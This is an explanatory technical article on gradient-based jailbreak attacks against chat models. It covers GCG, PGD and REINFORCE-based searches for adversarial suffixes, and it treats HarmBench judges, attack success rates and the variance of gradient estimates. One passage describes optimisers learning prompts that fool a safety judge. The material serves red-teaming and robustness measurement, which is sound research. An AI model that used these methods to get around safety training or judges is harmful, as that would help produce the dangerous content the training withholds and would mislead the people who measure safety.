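# REINFORCE gradients in discrete prompt attacks on language models: how they work, their variance and their compute cost

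## Prompts, responses and attacks that aim at one fixed response

An adversarial prompt attack on a language model searches for input text that makes the model produce something its developers trained it to withhold. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things such as malware or harassment, and researchers run attacks to find out how well that training works. In a gradient-based attack, the researcher has a copy of the model's weights and uses derivatives computed from them to decide which parts of the prompt to change. The model under attack is called the target model, and its weights stay fixed.

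Since 2023, most gradient-based attacks have searched for a prompt that makes one fixed response likely. The researcher chooses this response in advance, usually a short opening in which the model agrees to the request. A newer kind of attack instead uses a gradient estimator called REINFORCE to raise the expected score of whatever the model writes. It uses nearly all the same techniques as the older attacks, and the argument for it starts from one of their weaknesses.

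### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, put the size of that list at about 32,000 for models like Meta's Llama. Given all the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

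$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the model gives the first token of a three-token response a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 once the first is in place, and the third 0.9. The response then has probability 0.36. Products like this shrink quickly as responses get longer, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative of that sum is the cross-entropy of the response:

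$$\mathrm{CE}(y \mid x) = -\log P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In the example it is about 1.02. It is zero when the model is certain to produce exactly this response. Lowering it is the same as raising the response's probability.

The model's response depends on its token probabilities and on the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every position, so it returns the same text each time, called the greedy response. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so a single prompt has many possible responses.

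### The prompt as a matrix

An attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes, as attacks on image classifiers can with a pixel, because there are no values between one token and another. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $10^{90}$ sequences.

The usual way around this is to write the prompt as a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry. Each row has a 1 in the column of the token at that position and 0 everywhere else, so the table is called a one-hot matrix. The model's first operation multiplies each row by a table of learned vectors, which for a one-hot row selects the chosen token's vector. The multiplication also works on a row with 0.7 in one column and 0.3 in another. The result is a weighted average of two tokens' vectors, which the rest of the network can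 process even though it doesn't correspond to any actual token.

If the entries of $X$ may take any value between 0 and 1 (a continuous relaxation), $\log P(y \mid X)$ is a differentiable function of $X$, and backpropagation gives its gradient $G$, with one number for every token at every position. Replacing token $a$ with token $v$ at position $i$ should change the log-probability by roughly $G_{i,v} - G_{i,a}$. The second term is the same for every candidate $v$, so the first is enough to rank the candidates at a given position. This estimate can be badly off because it extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change to a complete swap. GCG and PGD, the two attacks that matter most here, deal with that error differently.

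### The affirmative response

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set the pattern for later work. They leave the user's request $r$ unchanged and append a suffix $s$ of tokens that the attack may choose freely. They considered using a complete harmful text as the target response but decided against it, because a request has many possible answers and the model may be far more likely to produce some of them than the one the researcher wrote. A complete text also fits only one request.

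They settled on the affirmative response, an opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The intuition was that a model which has started this way is in a kind of "mode" and will carry on. Asking for the first word alone turned out to be too loose: a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "Sure" more likely. The single-target objective is then

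$$\max_{s} \; \log P(y_{\text{affirmative}} \mid r \oplus s)$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Equivalently, the attack minimises the cross-entropy of the affirmative response, and this cross-entropy is its loss.

### One step of GCG, one step of PGD

The search method in the same paper is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Each step starts by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot rows of the suffix. With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps. It then builds 512 candidate prompts, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the target model on all 512 to compute their exact losses and moves to the candidate with the lowest loss, even if that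 loss is higher than the current prompt's. The standard run has 500 steps.

GCG therefore uses the gradient only to propose token swaps, and chooses among them by exact evaluation. This separation seems to matter a lot. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open model Vicuna 7B output exact strings, GCG succeeded for 88% of them. AutoPrompt, a similar method that picks one position before testing any swaps, succeeded for 25%. GBDA and PEZ, two earlier methods that rely on gradient descent, succeeded for none.

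*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) made descending directly on the relaxed prompt viable by controlling the relaxation error more carefully, after that earlier result had made the approach seem unlikely to work. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) represents the relaxed prompt as a matrix whose rows are mixtures of tokens. One step goes as follows.

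1. A gradient step changes all the entries of all the rows at once. Afterwards the rows generally no longer add up to one.
2. A first projection moves each row to the nearest valid mixture. In effect it subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets anything negative to zero, so that (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.65, 0.35, 0).
3. A second projection limits how mixed a row may be. The measure is $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, which is zero for a single pure token. With a cap of 0.3, the row (0.65, 0.35, 0) moves to about (0.82, 0.18, 0).
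4. Discretisation takes the largest entry in each row, which gives a real prompt. PGD computes the loss of that prompt and remembers it if it is the best so far, while the relaxed matrix carries on from where it was.

The zeros from the first projection narrow the search. In one run on Falcon 7B Instruct, whose vocabulary has about 65,000 entries, the projections left around 10 candidate tokens per position. Discretisation is PGD's weakness, because a step may leave the actual prompt unchanged, whereas a GCG step always changes it. Geisler and colleagues report that many iterations can pass before PGD finds a better discrete prompt. However, each PGD iteration tests one prompt rather than hundreds, and in their experiments PGD matched GCG in as little as a tenth of the time.

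### Judges, HarmBench and the attack success rate

People run such attacks mainly to measure robustness. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system, as the way companies find and fix weaknesses before deployment, and notes that manual red teaming cannot cover the range of situations a model will meet. Developers can run these attacks because they have the model weights that the attacks require. A successful attack proves that a harmful response is reachable, but a failed search does not rule one out.

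Evaluating an attack also requires a criterion for success. Early papers searched the response for stock refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists about thirty, including "I'm sorry" and "illegal", and counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of them. This rule counts gibberish as a success and a fully compliant response as a failure if it mentions that the activity is illegal.

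The replacement for phrase matching is a judge, a language model that reads the request and the response and decides whether the attack succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B as a judge. Its verdicts matched human labels in 93.2% of cases on their validation set, against 69.9% for phrase matching. Their instructions count a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if the result would not work, such as code with bugs, so that the target model's competence does not affect the measurement. Discussing the behaviour without attempting it does not count.

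The judge comes with a test set, also named HarmBench, of 510 harmful behaviours. The 200 "standard" ones, which are self-contained text requests, are the usual ground for comparing prompt attacks. For a behaviour $b$ and the $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that an attack has produced for it, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, b\big)$$

$f_T(x_i)$ is the target model's greedy response, cut off at $T$ tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in it and 0 otherwise. HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512 because, under the older phrase-matching metrics, the choice of length alone could shift the ASR by up to 30%. It also forbids attacks from optimising against the test judge and supplies a second judge, built on Mistral 7B, for methods that need verdicts during the search. This rule has little effect on single-target attacks, whose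 loss doesn't involve a judge, but it complicates attacks that maximise a judge's score.

It is unclear how far to trust these success rates, because they depend on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 HarmBench responses. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful responses (recall 0.974), but only 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. At that precision, a reported ASR of 60% would mean a true rate of about 50%. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges had recall from 0.06 to 0.65, so they would give very different success rates for the same responses.

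*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a harsher assessment of judges, which did only slightly better than chance against its 6,642 human labels of responses to several attacks, including GCG and a REINFORCE version of GCG. The labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and accuracy over everything an attack produces would be higher. However, the remaining errors mostly inflate the ASR, so small differences between attacks are suspect.

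### When a better loss is not a stronger attack

The single-target objective rests on the hope that a model which opens with agreement will go on to comply. Write $A$ for the event that the response begins with the affirmative response. Then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = P(A \mid x)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid A, x) + P(\neg A \mid x)\,P(\text{harmful} \mid \neg A, x)$$

A single-target attack increases $P(A \mid x)$ without optimizing the other factors. For example, one prompt might produce the opening 60% of the time, with the model then complying in 5% of those cases, while another produces it only 10% of the time, with the model then complying in 90%. If other openings never lead to harm, the first prompt has the lower loss but succeeds with probability 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the second.

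An attack can make a model likely to give the target opening without making the full response harmful. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows a GCG attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B in which the model gives the affirmative opening with more than 60% probability. For an opening of around 20 tokens, that is an average of about 97% per token, so the optimiser had very little left to gain. The model still finished the response harmlessly. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports more generally that models repeat the agreeable opening and then refuse.

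The best measurements come from *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024), which ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled every response by hand. About 90% failed on each model. More importantly, lowering the loss did little to raise the success rate. Prompts with a lower loss produced fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and off-topic responses, and the failure rate stayed above 80% however low the loss went. To rule out a weak optimiser as the cause, Zhu and colleagues then started the model's response with the affirmative text and let the model continue, which makes the loss zero by construction. Refusals vanished, but the success rate barely improved. A response had to be complete, detailed and realistic to count as a success, which is a stricter standard than HarmBench's, so the 90% failure rate does not translate into a HarmBench ASR of 10%.

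The wording of the target also caused problems. Llama 3 tends to open with "Here" and seldom with "Sure", so an attack with the original wording had to push the model toward unfamiliar phrasing. Dropping "Sure" from the target lowered the loss and made the attack succeed more often.

Researchers working on image classifiers had already met this problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, though nearly all had survived attacks supposedly tailored to them. A recurring fault in the earlier attacks was a loss that did not track success. They recommend a consistent loss function, in which a better value always means a stronger attack, because even a perfect optimiser may fail without one.

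One of their cases is a defence that flags an image as adversarial if the classifier's scores for it shift too much when someone adds random noise. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks maximise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, but abnormal confidence can trigger the detector, so harder optimisation made the attack easier to catch. Without using a better optimiser, Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective so that the image's scores would resemble those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero when they also averaged that objective over the noise.

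A low ASR can be misread as robustness in a language model, and a 7B model trained by Mazeika and colleagues may be an example. They ran GCG inside the training loop, penalising the probability of the fixed target string and rewarding a fixed refusal. GCG then succeeded against the model only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B. The protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, including ones in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. Some of the gain was probably real, but some of it looks like resistance to one particular way of starting a sentence, and the two can't be distinguished using a single-target attack.

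Geisler and colleagues (2025) conclude that the affirmative objective does not meet the consistency requirement. They replace the fixed target with the judge's expected score over the responses the model would give, and REINFORCE estimates the gradient of this expected score.

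## Williams's score-function gradient and the two ways to apply it to prompts

The judge's expected score is an average over responses that the target model picks at random, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a random choice. The method that Geisler and colleagues use for this is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied small neural networks whose units produce random outputs. Such a network receives an input, produces an output and gets a single number in return, the reward. Nothing indicates which unit deserved the credit or which output would have been better. Williams's rule then changes each weight $w$ by

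$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial w}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, $R$ is the reward and $y$ is the output of the unit that $w$ belongs to. The baseline $b$ is meant to reduce noise and may be zero. The last factor is the score function, which gives the direction to move $w$ to make $y$ more likely. The higher the reward, the further the rule moves the weights in that direction.

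Williams proved that the average of this update is $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward, so the estimate is unbiased. Any single update may point the wrong way, but the errors average out over many draws. He had no general proof that the rule converges, and he expected it to get stuck in local optima as other gradient methods do.

The estimator predates Williams's work. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, trace it to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on nuclear reactor design. It is also called the "score-function estimator" or the "likelihood-ratio method". Williams called it REINFORCE, the name that stuck in reinforcement learning.

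### The derivation

Let $X$ be the prompt matrix with its entries relaxed to values between 0 and 1, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for response $y$. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(X) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid X)}[R(y)] = \sum_y P(y \mid X)\,R(y)$$

The sum covers every response up to some maximum length. There are astronomically many of them, but a finite number. The gradient follows in four lines:

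$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_X J(X) &= \nabla_X \sum_y P(y \mid X)\,R(y) \\
&= \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_X P(y \mid X) \\
&= \sum_y P(y \mid X)\,R(y)\,\nabla_X \log P(y \mid X) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid X)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_X \log P(y \mid X)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition. The second moves the gradient inside the sum, which is always allowed for a finite sum, and treats $R(y)$ as a constant because it doesn't contain $X$. The third uses the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$, rearranged as $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. This requires every response to have a probability above zero, which holds for a language model that samples from its full vocabulary. The fourth line writes the result as an average.

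The third line is the one that makes the method practical. Nobody can compute the sum in the second line, and it isn't an average over anything one could sample. Once each term has the factor $P(y \mid X)$ in front, one can sample $K$ responses from the model and take the mean:

$$\hat{G} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(y^{(k)})\,\nabla_X \log P(y^{(k)} \mid X)$$

The responses must be sampled from the same distribution that appears inside the logarithm, or the estimate is biased. The 2025 attack chooses some of its responses instead of sampling them, so its estimate is biased by design.

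Backpropagation is enough to compute the score function. A language model is a deterministic network up to the point where it samples a token, and Williams showed that backpropagation can handle the deterministic parts of a network while his rule handles the random ones. The log-probability of a response is the negative of its cross-entropy, so its gradient is the one a single-target attack would compute if that response were the target. A REINFORCE gradient is therefore a weighted sum of single-target gradients, with the model's own responses as the targets and their rewards as the weights.

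The log-probability is a sum over tokens, but the reward is one number for the whole response, so the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token, whether or not that token affected the judge's verdict. Williams covered this case as a task in which the reward arrives only at the end of an episode. He found this version especially slow and attributed this to the way it spreads credit evenly over everything that happened in the episode.

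### What the judge may and may not depend on

The derivation never differentiates $R$. A small change to $X$ changes how often the model produces each response but not the response's text, so the reward for each text stays the same and enters the formula as a plain number. The reward could come from a judge that answers yes or no, a list of refusal phrases, a program that tests whether some code runs, or a person. Mohamed and colleagues describe the estimator as suitable for any function one can evaluate, including black-box simulators.

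The second line did assume that $R$ depends on $X$ only through the response. If the judge also reads the attacked prompt, the reward is $R(y, X)$ and the product rule adds a term:

$$\nabla_X\, \mathbb{E}[R(y, X)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y, X)\,\nabla_X \log P(y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_X R(y, X)\big]$$

The first term accounts for changes in which responses the model gives. The second accounts for changes in the score of a given response, which occur because the judge reads different text alongside it. Computing the second term requires a differentiable judge, and the gradient is wrong without it.

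If the judge receives only the response and the original request, $\nabla_X R$ is zero and the extra term vanishes. Williams's proof relies on the same condition, that the weight has no influence on the reward once the output is fixed. Geisler and colleagues' objective allows the reward to depend on the attacked prompt, but in their experiments the judge receives the response with the original request. This also prevents the adversarial suffix from directly affecting the judge's score.

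### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt leads to just three possible responses: a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. Let $u$ be the share of a new token mixed into one position of the prompt, so that $u = 0$ is the current prompt and $u = 1$ is the prompt with that token swapped in completely. Assume that the three probabilities are proportional to $0.7$, $0.2e^{u}$ and $0.1e^{3u}$, which means that the new token favours the full answer. At $u = 0$ the values are:

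| Response | Probability | Slope of probability | Score (slope ÷ probability) | Reward | Reward × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Full answer | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The exact gradient of the expected reward is the sum of reward times slope, or $0.5 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.25 = 0.30$. The mean of the REINFORCE estimate is the sum of the last column weighted by the probabilities, or $0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 0.30$. Raising $u$ from 0 to 0.01 lifts the expected reward from 0.2000 to about 0.2030, which matches this gradient.

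A single sample gives 0, 0.25 or 2.5, never 0.30, and 70% of the time it gives 0. Four sampled responses will all be refusals about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and then the estimated gradient is zero.

The scores average to zero: $0.7 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2.5 = 0$. This is true of any distribution because the probabilities sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the mean of the estimate, which is why Williams could subtract a baseline without introducing bias.

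### The target model as the policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the probability distribution from which actions are sampled, and training adjusts its parameters. There are two ways to define the policy when applying REINFORCE to prompts, and they have quite different requirements.

Geisler and colleagues treat the target model as the policy and the tokens of its response as the actions. The policy's parameters would normally be the model's weights, but these stay fixed in an attack, so the prompt takes their place. The attacker samples responses from the target model and differentiates the target's log-probability of each one with respect to the prompt matrix. The gradient has to pass through the whole network, so the attacker needs a copy of the target's weights, but the judge can remain a black box. An interface that returns log-probabilities as well as text would let the attacker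 compare prompts but not compute this gradient.

In exchange, the attacker gets a lot of information from each response, because one backward pass gives an estimate for every possible single-token swap.

The gradient is exact only for the relaxed prompt. For a complete swap it gives a first-order prediction, by the same linear extrapolation that single-target attacks rely on. In the example above, the prediction for the full swap is $0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50$, while the true value at $u = 1$ is about 0.70. The probabilities in that example follow a smooth formula all the way from one token to the other. Nothing guarantees that a real network behaves as smoothly on mixtures of tokens, which it never saw in training, and the predicted change may even have the wrong sign. Even with infinitely many sampled responses, the estimate would converge only to the exact gradient of the relaxed objective, and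 the prediction for the swap could still be wrong.

So REINFORCE changes the objective being differentiated, but the relaxation error is the same as in GCG and PGD. For GCG on Llama 3 8B, Geisler and colleagues found that random swaps did consistently worse than swaps chosen with a gradient, and concluded only that the gradient is "somewhat informative".

### A distribution over prompts as the policy

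The other option is to make the prompt itself the action. The attacker sets up a separate distribution $q_\phi(x)$ over prompts, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and the target model becomes part of the environment that the action meets. The objective is now the average reward over both prompts and responses. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\phi,\; y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\,\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(x)\big]$$

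The same derivation applies to the pair $(x, y)$. The probability of the pair is $q_\phi(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, so its logarithm is $\log q_\phi(x) + \log P(y \mid x)$. The second term doesn't contain $\phi$, so its gradient with respect to $\phi$ is zero.

The attacker therefore does not need the target model's probabilities. They sample a prompt, submit it, have the response scored, and differentiate only the prompt's log-probability under $q_\phi$, which they built. This works on a model whose interface returns only text.

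At its simplest, $q_\phi$ picks each prompt token independently, from a table of probabilities for each position. It can also be a language model that writes prompts, as in attacks that train a prompt generator. For the table, the score function for a position is the one-hot row of the sampled token minus the row of current probabilities. Suppose one position has three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that prompts with these tokens earn average rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The mean reward is then 0.20. The expected gradient for each token's logit (the number that the softmax function turns into a probability) is the token's probability times its average reward minus that mean, or 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.20) = −0.05 for the first token. The other two gradients are −0.03 and +0.08, so probability moves to the third token.

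This approach involves no relaxation, because every prompt the target receives consists of real tokens and the reward reflects how the target responds to them. A judge that reads the prompt also adds no extra term to the gradient, since the prompt is now part of the sample and $\phi$ enters only through the probability of drawing it. The attack can still learn to fool such a judge. If an odd prompt gets a high score even though the response is harmless, its reward is high and the gradient correctly increases its probability.

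The drawback is that the reward for one prompt gives no information about tokens that weren't in it, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 most tokens will never be sampled. The search can also settle too early, because a token that happens to be sampled early and earn a reward becomes more likely to be sampled again. For a version of the rule with two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline, Williams notes that the probabilities always end up entirely on one action. There is some chance it will be the worse one, even though the average step always favours the better one.

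### Backpropagating through the sampling step

Unlike REINFORCE, the pathwise gradient differentiates through the random choice, which it rewrites as a differentiable function of the parameters and independent noise. For example, a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ can be written as $y = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. With $z$ fixed, a small increase in $\mu$ raises $y$ by the same amount, and backpropagation can carry the gradient from the reward through $y$ to $\mu$.

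In the same 1992 paper, Williams describes this as "backpropagating through random number generators" and points out that it fails for units that output 0 or 1. With the noise held fixed, slightly raising the probability of a 1 almost never changes the output, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere, and the same is true for tokens.

The usual remedy is the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. One way to sample a token exactly is to add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and pick the token with the largest total. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), by Jang, Gu and Poole, replaces the picking step with a softmax, which returns a mixture of all the tokens. A temperature controls how mixed it is. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the noise values are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3, the exact method picks the first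 token. The relaxed sample is about (0.49, 0.42, 0.09) at a temperature of 1 and about (0.82, 0.18, 0.00) at 0.1.

The mixture is differentiable, but it is not what the model would output. According to *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021), the resulting gradient is unbiased for the relaxed objective but biased for the original one. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for Jang, Gu and Poole's "straight-through" variant, which uses real tokens in the forward pass and the mixture only for the gradient.

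People accept the bias because the variance is usually lower. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) calls REINFORCE's variance prohibitive unless one takes care to reduce it. But Mohamed and colleagues explain that the variance of a pathwise gradient depends on how steeply the reward can change, and that for steep functions it can exceed the variance of the score-function estimator. This may matter when the reward is a judge's score. Geisler and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge's score was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it must change steeply somewhere in between.

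Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, applied the relaxation to the input text. Their attack, GBDA, keeps a table of token probabilities for each position, like the simple $q_\phi$ above, but trains it with pathwise gradients instead of rewards alone. The targets were text classifiers, which output a set of class scores, so there was no response to sample. GBDA cut the accuracy of the language model BERT on a news classification task from about 95% to 2.5%. Because the loss it minimises is only an approximation, GBDA then draws real texts from the table until one succeeds. It never succeeded, however, when Zou and colleagues used it to make Vicuna output exact strings.

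Attacking a chat model through a judge requires relaxing the response as well as the prompt. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) do this with a method called GBRT. They apply Gumbel-softmax to the prompt and to every token the target generates, feed each mixed token back in to produce the next, and pass the mixed response to a safety classifier, which serves as the judge. The gradient then flows back through the judge, the response and the target model to the prompt. This requires the weights of both models and a judge that accepts mixtures of the target's tokens as input. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work with targets available only through an API or with rule-based judges.

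Their experiments used a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA as both target and judge, and each method produced 200 prompts. A larger, separately trained classifier then checked the results. The figures are the percentage of prompts that were unique and led to an unsafe response:

| Method | Judge used in training | Independent judge, reading prompt and response | Independent judge, reading response only |
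|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 71 | 33 | 12 |
| GBRT, judge sees only the response | 24 | 42 | 57 |
| Language model trained with GBRT to write prompts | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| Language model trained with reinforcement learning to write prompts | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The first two rows show what happens when the judge's input includes the optimised prompt. Plain GBRT appears to succeed 71% of the time, but only 12% of its prompts succeed when an independent judge scores the response alone. The extra term had led the optimiser to prompts that made harmless responses look unsafe. Replacing the prompt in the judge's input with the fixed word "Hi" prevented this, and the success rate on responses rose to 57%. The fix didn't help on a version of LaMDA with additional safety training, where the response-only variant fell to 3% and plain GBRT reached 20%.

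Wichers and colleagues take their results as evidence that using the judge's gradient works better than using only its score. The last two rows are the fairest test, since both methods train a language model to write the prompts. The gradient-based method leads there by 19% to 12% or 20% to 11%, depending on what the judge reads. This modest lead comes from a single GBRT training run on a small model. The other GBRT variants can choose tokens freely without having to produce fluent text, while human raters gave the reinforcement-learning prompts the maximum score for coherence. The larger gaps therefore partly reflect an easier search.

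Response length is a further limitation of GBRT, which backpropagates through every generation step. Wichers and colleagues fixed responses at four tokens during training and expect this to miss harms that only show up in longer text. REINFORCE treats the sampled response as fixed text when computing the gradient, and Geisler and colleagues could use responses of up to 128 tokens.

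## Why the estimate is noisy and what baselines can do

A single-target attack always computes the same gradient for the same prompt because its target never changes, whereas a REINFORCE gradient depends on which responses are sampled from the target model. The REINFORCE estimate is correct on average, but each attack step uses only a few responses, so a typical estimate also has to be close to the average. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) attributes the noise to the estimator using only the reward of each response, and no information about how the reward depends on the response.

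### Rare rewards

Suppose the judge gives a response a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Write $S = \nabla_X \log P(y \mid X)$ for the score of a sampled response, so that the one-sample estimate is $RS$. It is zero unless the response earns the reward. Let $m$ be the average of $S$ over rewarded responses only, and $v$ the average of its squared length $\|S\|^2$ over the same responses. Then

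$$\mathbb{E}[RS] = p\,m, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|RS\|^2 = p\,v$$

The variance is the mean squared distance from the average, which works out as $pv - p^2\|m\|^2$. Dividing by the squared length of the true gradient gives the relative variance:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(RS)}{\|\mathbb{E}[RS]\|^2} = \frac{v}{p\,\|m\|^2} - 1 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} - 1$$

The ratio $v/\|m\|^2$ measures how much the prompt changes implied by the rewarded responses differ. It is 1 if they are identical and can't be lower, which gives the inequality. So even in the best case the relative variance grows as $1/p$. Averaging $K$ independent responses divides the relative variance by $K$, so the number of responses needed for a given accuracy also grows as $1/p$.

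| $p$ | Chance that four responses include a rewarded one | Responses for an even chance of one reward | Responses for a typical error of half the gradient (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 7 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 69 | 396 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 693 | 3,996 |

For $p = 0.001$, the chance in the second column is $1 - 0.999^4 \approx 0.4\%$, and the 693 is $\log 0.5 / \log 0.999$ rounded up. An attack that samples four responses per step would get a gradient of exactly zero in 99.6% of steps. GCG may still work with a rough gradient, since it uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, but it can't rank tokens when the gradient is zero.

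The problem is worst at the start of an attack and eases as the attack begins to work. Geisler and colleagues say that plain sampling is probably inefficient at the start, when harmful responses are rare, so they choose some of the responses instead of sampling them all. In the extreme case, the attack rewards only one string of randomly chosen tokens, which plain sampling will practically never find.

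Even ordinary phrases quickly become rare in a language model's samples as they get longer. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) drew four million texts from the small model GPT-2 and searched them for phrases from ordinary English passages (*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*). None of the phrases of seven or more tokens appeared.

### Longer responses

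The score of a response is a sum with one term per token, $S = \sum_t s_t$, where $s_t$ is the gradient of $\log P(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. With the earlier tokens fixed, $s_t$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens, for the same reason that the scores of whole responses do. Each term is therefore uncorrelated with the terms before it, and the squared lengths simply add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|s_t\|^2$$

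If all tokens contribute equally, a 128-token response has 6.4 times the expected squared score of a 20-token one, but the useful part of the gradient may not grow with length. If the first 20 tokens determine the judge's verdict, the scores of the other 108 average to zero even among rewarded responses, so they increase $v$ and leave $m$ unchanged.

In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare this accumulation of noise to a random walk. They found that response length alone predicts the noise poorly, because a token's contribution depends on how certain the model was. They approximate the contribution by $1 - 2P(y_t) + \sum_v P(v)^2$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is 0.5 when two tokens each have probability 0.5, and 0.0002 when the model picks a token with probability 0.99 over a single alternative. When they trained models on maths problems, the longer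 responses to a given problem had smaller squared scores by this measure. Their gradients are with respect to weights, but a prompt gradient passes through the same output probabilities, so near-certain tokens should add little noise there too.

### Subtracting a baseline

The standard remedy is the baseline that Williams's rule subtracts from the reward. What holds for a constant also holds for any baseline $b$ that is independent of the sampled response:

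$$\mathbb{E}[(R - b)\,S] = \mathbb{E}[RS] - \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}[RS]$$

The last step holds because scores average to zero. According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), the baseline may depend on the prompt or on anything else independent of the response, but not on the response itself. If $b$ were the response's own reward, for example, the estimate would always be zero.

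Since the mean is fixed, the constant baseline with the lowest variance is the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|S\|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R^2\|S\|^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|S\|^2}$$

The baseline that minimises variance is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with large scores. Li and colleagues trace this result to 1991. Many papers use the plain expected reward instead. *MMR1* (2025) presents the expected reward as the minimiser, while *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) says, more carefully, that the two coincide "under suitable conditions". One such condition is that the squared score is unrelated to the reward.

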